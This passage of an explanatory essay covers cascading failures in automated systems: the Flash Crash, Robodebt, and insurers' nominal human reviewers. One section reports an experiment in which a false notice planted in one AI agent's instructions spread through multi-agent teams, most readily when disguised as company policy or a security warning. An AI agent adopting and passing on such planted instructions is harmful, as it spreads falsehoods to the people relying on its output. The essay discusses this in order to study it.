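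A pause in one market does not protect the others. FOW describes a second shortage of buyers beginning at about 2:45, and *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, moving to other venues and spreading the disruption within minutes. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in all share markets. CME Group had an interest in this proposal because its own safeguard had worked, but the argument is sound for any markets that trade claims on the same companies.

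People have disagreed about the cause ever since. The regulators' report gave the large sale a central role. *The Flash Crash*, a research presentation based on the exchange's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" and also pointed to bad economic news from Europe. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

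The research is good evidence that the fast traders did nothing unusual, but it doesn't settle whether they contributed. Passing contracts on quickly is harmless when somebody else wants to keep them. It became dangerous when a seller was measuring demand by volume, though neither side had to depart from its normal rule. Of the available explanations, Chilton's fits the evidence best, but it does little to help investors who sold at the bottom work out whom to sue.

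### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called an accident "normal" if the structure of a system makes it inevitable, even if rare. Perrow thought two conditions together produce these accidents. One is complex interaction, in which components affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, in which one event follows another so directly that there is little slack for noticing a problem, intervening or finding a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so somebody usually has time to deal with a mistake in one department before it reaches another.

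The Flash Crash meets both conditions. Nobody running the selling program could see how much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and the decisive moves took less than a second. The five-second pause loosened the coupling but left the interactions as complicated as before.

The book prices fit Perrow's account less well. Neither seller had foreseen the loop, but Eisen needed only a few observations and some multiplication to understand it. The coupling was also loose, since hours passed between price changes and either seller could have intervened at any time. This slack didn't help until somebody noticed the prices, but restoring ordinary ones then took only a day, which may be the best evidence in the case for Perrow's view that loose coupling limits the damage.

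The advertising example hardly fits Perrow's account. Its interactions are hidden, as his first condition requires, but there is no accident. Ana misses the job advertisement on an ordinary day, and somebody like her will miss it tomorrow. Perrow was also thinking mainly of small failures that combine, whereas the components in these cases worked as specified.

The invented benefit agency resembles the dam. Its four components form a simple line, and the damage comes from how quickly a flag stops a payment. HMRC later loosened that coupling by giving claimants a month to reply before it stopped Child Benefit, much as the five-second pause did in the futures market. On Perrow's theory, adding components to catch errors would be riskier than adding a delay, because safety devices create new interactions.

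A weakness of the theory is that neither complexity nor coupling has an agreed unit of measurement, so after an accident it is easy to describe almost any system as complex and tightly coupled. Coupling is more useful to a deployer, who can at least measure the time between a flag and its consequence.

### One planted error among AI agents

Researchers can measure some of this directly in teams of AI agents, because they can choose which agents receive whose messages and then follow one error through the team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. They did this with teams of three or four agents built in six software frameworks. They counted an agent as having adopted the error if its output repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if the output explicitly rejected the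 notice.

In five frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, where agents worked in a fixed sequence, an average of 89.2% did. The teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the error.

In two frameworks with a central supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole team, while an error planted in an ordinary worker produced an infection rate of 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Xie and colleagues infer that the supervisor blocks errors from workers. They may be right, but if the rate is a share of agents, as in their other test, one infected worker in a team of four would already bring it to 25%. The lower rates would mean that in many runs even the worker given the false instruction didn't adopt it, perhaps because the supervisor never gave it any work.

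The paper also offers a mathematical model, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Each time an agent reads a message containing the error, it has a probability β of adopting it. An agent that has adopted the error drops it again with probability δ per round. For an agent that reads n colleagues who all repeat the error, the chance of adoption is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

In a group of five agents that all read one another, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the chance that an agent adopts a message after reading it once, at 0.37. At that rate, four messages give an 84% chance of adoption, even if all four repeat a single source. They used a meaningless codeword, so the estimate measures how readily agents copy text, not how readily they believe it.

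From the model they derive a condition for a small error to grow:

β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections feed messages back into the group. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another. With their estimate of 0.025 for δ, the left side is 1.48, and the error's reach at first grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round. The booksellers' factor of 1.27 is also a growth factor per round.

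If no output in a chain ever returns to an earlier agent, ρ(A) is zero however long the chain is, so this condition predicts that a small error will not grow. Yet the planted notice reached nearly every agent in the chains that Xie and colleagues tested. The condition detects feedback, but an error in a chain only has to be passed on to do damage. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

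Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to remove with time. As evidence, they report that a team had gone through 1.0 rounds with the error when the researchers intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This is a reason to act early, since the error had already affected more material by each later step, but it doesn't show that a later correction was less likely to succeed.

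The near-total spread also depends on where the error started. Developers build agents to follow their instructions, so an agent that relies on a false notice in those instructions is in one sense working as specified. When Xie and colleagues instead put an undisguised false claim in a message, it rarely reached the team's final output, although in one framework it did so in 46.7% of runs on math problems. False claims disguised as company policy or security warnings reached it far more often.

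## How the Robodebt scheme removed the person and its organisation missed the harm

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme used rule-based automation and no machine learning. In the Flash Crash, each program followed a rule that made sense on its own. Robodebt is a simpler case because one of its components applied a rule that government lawyers had questioned before the launch. Most of the harm came from that rule and from how officials and ministers responded to objections.

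Much of what the public knows about the scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy.

### From a tax record to a debt collector

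The chain had six steps:

1. The tax office supplied the pay that employers had reported for each person, as one figure for the tax year or part of it.
2. A data match compared that figure with the income the person had declared to Human Services each fortnight while claiming benefits.
3. If the two differed, the system sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
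4. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or simply agreed with the figure, the system divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period.
5. Wherever this average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. It turned the total into a debt and could add a 10% penalty.
6. Human Services collected the debt by reducing current benefits, taking tax refunds or using private debt collectors.

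Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) places averaging earlier, in the comparison that triggered the letter (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*). In both accounts, the debt was based on averaged income unless the recipient provided better evidence.

Human Services had matched tax data for years. The difference was in what happened after a match:

| Task | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
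|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment | The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years |
| Checking the file | A compliance officer looked for an explanation | In most cases, nobody did |
| Contacting the person | The officer tried to settle the discrepancy with them | The system sent a letter |
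| Finding missing pay details | The officer required the employer to supply them | The recipient had to find them |
| Averaging | Officers used it in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | The system applied it automatically |

Before Robodebt, officers used the match to decide which files to open. Under Robodebt, the match could produce a debt without anyone opening a file. HMRC's travel match shifted from diagnosis to control in the same way. From September 2016, Human Services sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission also thought officers had probably already recovered most of the money for the years in question, because they had started with the most promising files.

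### What averaging does to a year

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. While claiming, she correctly declares no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the system spreads it over 26 fortnights:

(13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) ÷ 26 = A$1,000.

The average is A$1,000 too low for each fortnight she worked and A$1,000 too high for each fortnight she didn't. These errors cancel over the year, but she claimed benefits only while she was out of work, so only the overestimates affect the result. The system therefore wrongly attributes A$13,000 of undeclared income to her.

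Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight for someone with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to A$50, so the system records an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With a 10% penalty, she would have to pay back A$6,435 of the A$6,500 she received.

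Now suppose her neighbour earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, claimed benefits in 13 of them and hid his wages. Averaging gives the right answer for him. But his tax record shows the same A$26,000 as hers, so only payslips or other dated records could tell the two cases apart.

More precise dates would have helped her. If her employer had given the 13 fortnights she worked as the period, the system would have assigned A$2,000 to each of them and nothing to the rest. But employers did not have to state anything narrower than the tax year, which was usually enough for the tax office. Exact dates would not have helped people whose hours changed from week to week. Students had a further problem because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide, as a researcher who wrote a study for the Royal Commission points out in The Conversation. A student who worked full-time until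 January and claimed benefits from February would have the wages and the benefits in the same tax year.

The law required Human Services to look at each fortnight's actual income, so that people received help when they needed it. The averaging error came from a component that worked as its designers intended. The system also had ordinary faults that programmers could have fixed, such as counting wages twice because it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same firm.

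### Silence as proof

A creditor normally has to prove a debt, but Robodebt required recipients to disprove it. Officers had been able to use legal powers to get pay details from employers, but under the scheme recipients had to find them without those powers. The scheme reached back about five years, while the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had claimed benefits.

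The system treated people who didn't reply to Human Services as if they had no answer, though the department could have asked their employers, as its officers had done before. There is a case for asking recipients first, because they know when they worked. A department also needs some way to act when people ignore its letters, or ignoring them would be the best way to keep an overpayment. But Human Services had good evidence that silence meant little, because only about 40% of people made contact in pilots in 2015. The letters went to addresses on file, which could be years out of date for someone who had stopped claiming, or to online accounts that the person no longer checked. Other people didn't understand the letter or thought their dealings with the department were long over.

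People who replied could also have their income averaged. Some logged in, saw the correct total for the year and confirmed it, as the letter instructed. Nobody warned them that the system would then average it. According to Human Services' own figures, 99,404 recipients had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76% of the people subject to the online system.

The department also made it hard to reach anyone who might have noticed an error. The staff who set up the system left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers were told to send recipients online too. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even someone with all her payslips could not see which step had gone wrong. An officer who read the file of the woman in the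 example would have seen that her claim began when her job ended.

### How many people, and at what cost

Published counts of the people affected differ because they count different groups:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments in the original plan, not people |
| About 648,000 | Members of the 2021 class action, including about 202,000 who received nothing from it, largely because their debts rested on payslips and similar evidence |
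| About 433,000 | People against whom the government unlawfully claimed debts |
| About 394,000 | People who could receive compensation under the 2021 settlement |
| About 381,000 | People from whom the government recovered money on those debts |

The best estimate is that 433,000 people had an unlawful debt. The debts came to at least A$1.763 billion, of which the government collected about A$751 million. It later refunded that money and cancelled the rest. Nobody knows how many of these people had been overpaid at all, because averaging could not show whether someone had been.

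Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Others first heard of their debt from a collector. Many people told the Federal Court they felt shame at being treated as welfare cheats, and some described thoughts of suicide. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

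The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission uncovered led to a second, which provides up to A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved it in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. People who paid towards an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). The budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

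### Why the warnings did not stop it

The legal problem came up before the scheme existed. Human Services set out the idea in a June 2014 minute without identifying legislation as an obstacle, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Late that year, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser there added that an averaged debt might be wrong.

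By February 2015, Human Services had told ministers in a written brief that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, said that no legislation was needed and claimed that income would be assessed in the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

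The Royal Commission rejected the innocent explanation that officials had dropped averaging in those eleven days, finding it not credible for anyone closely involved. The proposal still included 866,857 reviews, and its expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Changing the law would also have meant asking Parliament to alter retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the government could expect strong opposition.

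Public complaints began soon after the full launch in September 2016. By December, newspapers were carrying many reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, had written to the minister about averaging, the penalty and the lack of help from staff. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, but kept averaging. Ministers publicly insisted that the way income was assessed had not changed. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

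The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no law or case for this. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data, although the plan had always included this. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report against critics of the scheme.

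Tribunal members who heard recipients' appeals rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 rulings up to 30 May 2017, by Murphy's count. Human Services obtained other evidence in each of those cases, as the tribunal had directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal any of the rulings, though an appeal might have produced an authoritative decision. It also did not refer them to Social Services, as the departments' agreement required it to do. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so recipients had little chance of learning that others had won on the same point.

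In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised it or acted on it. The consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers had prepared a critical report on the scheme, but Human Services never took delivery of it. The government did not seek advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, until 2019, when two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

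These warnings came from different sources, but officials could deal with each one separately, without changing the scheme. They could settle an appeal, leave an opinion in draft or answer an investigator. That probably explains the delay better than a lack of information does.

### Four accounts of how organisations miss harm

To a recipient, Robodebt must have resembled what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called rule by nobody. In *The Human Condition* (1958) and *On Violence* (1970), she used the phrase for bureaucracies in which people can find no one to argue with or hold responsible, and she thought such rule can be among the cruellest. The phrase fits an unexplained debt notice much better than it fits the officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal and chose what to tell the Ombudsman. Arendt would hardly have accepted it as their excuse. In her 1964 essay "Personal Responsibility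 Under Dictatorship", she wrote that a court can ask a defendant who claims to have been a mere cog why he became one and remained one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a more gradual failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights and judged it acceptable each time. Every safe return made the next judgment easier. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved had come to regard the damage as normal, so they were not knowingly breaking rules.

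Vaughan's theory fits some of Robodebt well. Officers had long used averaging in a few cases, which may have made its wider use look like a small step. By the twenty-ninth tribunal ruling, correcting one debt and carrying on was presumably routine. But the theory cannot easily explain what happened in March 2015. The legal objection came before the scheme had started, so nobody had had time to get used to it. People who consider a practice normal also have little reason to leave it out of a proposal to Cabinet.

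Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that the way an organisation divides its work can keep information from people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. In Robodebt, one department ran the scheme while another, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and took little interest in the tribunal cases until mid-2018. Cabinet ministers could not have learned from the proposal that the scheme would use averaging.

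People hid the most important information, though. The Ombudsman asked the right question and received a false answer. Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would help with both lost and hidden information. Officials would have to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals that might need new legislation, and either complete a draft legal opinion within three months or record why they had not. Such rules help bring lost information to light, and anyone who wanted to withhold information would have to break them.

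In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks". An organisation creates one when it hands decisions to a rule or process and the staff who meet the public cannot change the outcome, while the people who could change it do not hear the complaints. Of the four ideas, this one best fits the daily running of Robodebt, partly because it allows for the sink to be deliberate, and Human Services left out the telephone number on purpose. This also deprived the department of useful information, since a claimant could have explained by phone in a minute why her average was wrong.

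By January 2017, complaints about Robodebt were in the national press and had reached the ministers who could have ended the scheme. The Royal Commission thought that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent at that point, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. The scheme continued for almost three more years because people with the power to stop it defended it, which an accountability sink doesn't explain.

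### Who decided

Nobody chose most individual debts or looked at them before they took effect, but the claim that nobody was responsible for the scheme is much less true, although this took time to establish. When Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation, which was reasonable given the evidence he had. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, many of which the recipients' lawyers had not seen before, and the drafts, emails and legal opinions among them showed who had known what.

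Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared from the proposal. She also sent information about him and five officials to Australia's anti-corruption body. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the body at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. An inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest concerning one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation.

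*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the resulting report from the National Anti-Corruption Commission, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services at the time. This does not clear the four of every criticism, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, and the investigators examined only certain events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not the scheme as a whole.

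The Independent Australia opinion article *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the investigators for hearing witnesses in private. The objection has some force, because the public can read the conclusions but could not watch the witnesses answer questions. A criminal trial will not give the public that chance either, because the investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Key admissions made during the inquiry are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

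## Reviewers who approve without deciding

A person's approval shows very little about what that person did. The officer who sent Joseph Pintarich's letter, for example, never read it. Requiring approval before an outcome takes effect is an obvious remedy for a scheme like Robodebt, which took officers out of most cases, but the people approving may be nominal reviewers, who formally approve an output without the time, information or power to change it. A chain can contain several of them.

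The two main examples are systems used by American health insurers, and neither uses AI agents. One predicts how long patients will need care, and the other compares claims with a list.

### Four tests of a real review

Suppose the invented benefit agency hires a caseworker to approve each suspension before the payment stops. First, she needs time to review each case. If 400 cases arrive in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, she has just over a minute for each.

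To find the chain's mistakes, she also needs information the chain didn't use, for example from a ferry booking or a phone call to the claimant. If her screen shows only a score of 74 and a residence query, she can confirm only that the score is above 70.

A competent reviewer knows enough about both the subject and the system. A caseworker who knows benefit law thoroughly may not know that airline data leaves out ferries.

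Finally, she must be able to reverse the outcome without even a small penalty. If approval takes one click and cancellation takes a written justification that her manager will read, she will probably cancel too rarely.

The caseworker has to pass all four tests, since an hour per case doesn't help if she can't open the file. The agency can partly check this by counting how many suspensions she reverses. The data match's flags were wrong 85% of the time. If the suspensions were wrong as often, a caseworker who reversed 2% of them could hardly be reviewing them. When a system is usually right, a low reversal rate is weaker evidence that cases aren't being reviewed, and the agency would learn more by slipping in some cases it knows are wrong.

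### nH Predict and Frances Walter

In 2019 Frances Walter, 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. She was insured by Security Health Plan through Medicare Advantage, a privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The insurer had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients. It estimated that Walter could leave after 16.6 days.

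Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported what happened next in a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth repeatedly cited the estimate in its assessments of her coverage. Two days before the denial, one of its medical directors cited the 16.6 days again in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month put her pain at the top of the scale and recorded that she couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. She spent her life savings while fighting the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

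A doctor took part in this decision but cited an estimate based on other people's stays, which can't show whether Walter was able to dress herself. The estimate also isn't a clean measure of how long people need to recover. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches bias in algorithms, told STAT that patients also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have bad insurance. The algorithm learns from those departures too.

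UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. By then, a case manager, often a therapist, gathered the records, ran the algorithm and either asked for more days or recommended a denial. A physician then made the final decision. According to internal documents, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it cut the limit to less than 1%. These targets came after Walter's denial, so they can't have caused it.

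The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined predicted stay of 100 days could stay a total of 101. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for about 16 days beyond that. If that patient were one of the ten, the case manager could keep them in care and meet the target only by discharging the other nine a total of about 15 days early.

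Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that NaviHealth fired her for missing its goals, including this target, and for late paperwork. She had got used to telling angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision. Psychologists might call that displacement of responsibility, but it also described the procedure accurately. Yet when case managers, who knew the patients, complained in 2021 that one physician kept overruling them, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". That physician may therefore have been making decisions without knowing much about the patients.

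UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict only helps families and providers plan care. NaviHealth said that it trained its physicians to read the whole file and didn't apply the 1% target to individual patients. Several former employees considered the algorithm useful and blamed the way managers applied it. The accounts of pressure come from a handful of these employees, most of them anonymous, though the documents support what they say about the targets. Even if the company is right that a physician made the final decision every time, some of those physicians could have added very little to the prediction.

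Patients' families sued in November 2023, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The court has dismissed most of their claims. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the families argue that using nH Predict broke a promise in the plan's documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

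UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability and says the case isn't suitable for a class action. The court has not certified a class. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts, and Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September. In a parallel case against Humana, another NaviHealth customer, a *Scheduling Order* (2026) allows arguments about certifying a class to continue until April 2027. Neither case has yet settled whether the physicians really made the decisions.

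News stories about the lawsuit often say nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. It adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

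### PXDX and the 1.2-second signature

Cigna, another large insurer, used a simpler system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign. In many states an insurer must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds.

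ProPublica (2023), working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

One of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay $350 for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor then read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

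Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and it disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the system denied only payment. Patients are suing Cigna as well. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October they asked a California federal court to certify a class of 3 million.

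Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PXDX, defended it on grounds of cost. Reviewing every claim by hand would take many more doctors, and a review can cost more than a cheap test. That is a reasonable argument for denying small claims automatically and handling mistakes on appeal, although Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. The argument doesn't justify putting a doctor's name on the letter, which suggests to the patient that somebody has already considered the case.

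If the reporting is accurate, the reviewers in the two systems compare as follows:

| | Time | Information | Competence | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth case manager | One had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week | Medical records and regular contact with patients | Often a licensed therapist | Could only recommend, and had a target to meet |
| NaviHealth physician | Unknown | Had the file, but one reportedly didn't read all of it | Doctor | Made the final decision |
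| Cigna medical director | 1.2 seconds a case on average | No patient file | Doctor | Unclear, and Cigna tracked the number of cases each month |

All three were qualified health professionals, so hiring better-qualified people would not have solved the problem.

### Why attentive reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who passes all four tests can still be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review, pooled experiments mostly on medical decisions and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

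Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into standard categories, and showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of the gap is probably there because correct suggestions helped, and the most experienced group had only five radiologists. Still, those five had the images and the training to read them, and they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

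*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why such problems are hard to fix with training. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automation. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. They also lose skills they don't use, so the operator who has to take over in an emergency is out of practice. And if the computer considers more factors than a person can follow, the operator can't check its reasoning and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

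A benefit agency would face the same problem after a few years. Its experienced caseworkers know what an honest traveller's file looks like because they used to investigate such cases themselves. Their successors will mostly have seen files that the chain had already marked as suspicious.

### Whether to require a reviewer

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the system fails, attention shifts from the officials who chose it to the frontline worker. Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show,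 with evidence the public can examine, that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. Others propose a named owner for each system.

PXDX fits Green's argument well, since a signature that took about a second was meant to meet a legal requirement for medical review. But there is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls about possible child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A fault had made their software show the wrong risk score for some families. The staff followed the software's recommendations less often when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. They had information about the call and the family that didn't depend on the score. The staff who checked payroll records in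 HMRC's pilot had a similar advantage.

The strongest argument for keeping reviewers is that they may be the only people in the chain who can notice a fact that nobody designed the chain to handle. Green's objection is convincing against a law that requires only a human signature, but less so against one that requires the agency to prove that its reviewers find errors, which is close to what he proposes.

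### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island accident, where a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators, who had relied on the information that the designers gave them.

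In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system left participants with six, four, two or one possible interventions. Having fewer options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who used automated systems, some of which may have been rule-based. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where a system assigned work or recommended decisions. The five finance workers had to explain loan decisions they had not made. One recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell them was that he was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they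 had few ways to give it that information.

Among the other workers, the doctors made the final decision themselves. A recruiting director could formally reject the system's recommendation, but he had to explain any rejection to his team, whereas nobody had to explain following it. Having to explain only rejections is a mild version of the penalty in the fourth test.

Lee and colleagues call the finance workers' position an asymmetry between accountability and authority. The interviews show that these workers had to face the customers, but not that their employers punished them for the system's mistakes, so the interviews support only part of Elish's account. Interviews with sixteen volunteers also can't show how common the problem is. The workers wanted only to know why the system had refused a customer and what the customer could change to get a different answer.

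## Which psychological mechanisms of ordinary harm still apply to people

The finance worker who told his friends he was sorry knew about a bad outcome but had no power over it. Social psychologists have mostly studied people who could stop harming someone but carry on instead. Their research describes mechanisms that make carrying on easier, such as obedience, distance from the victim and the presence of other people who could act.

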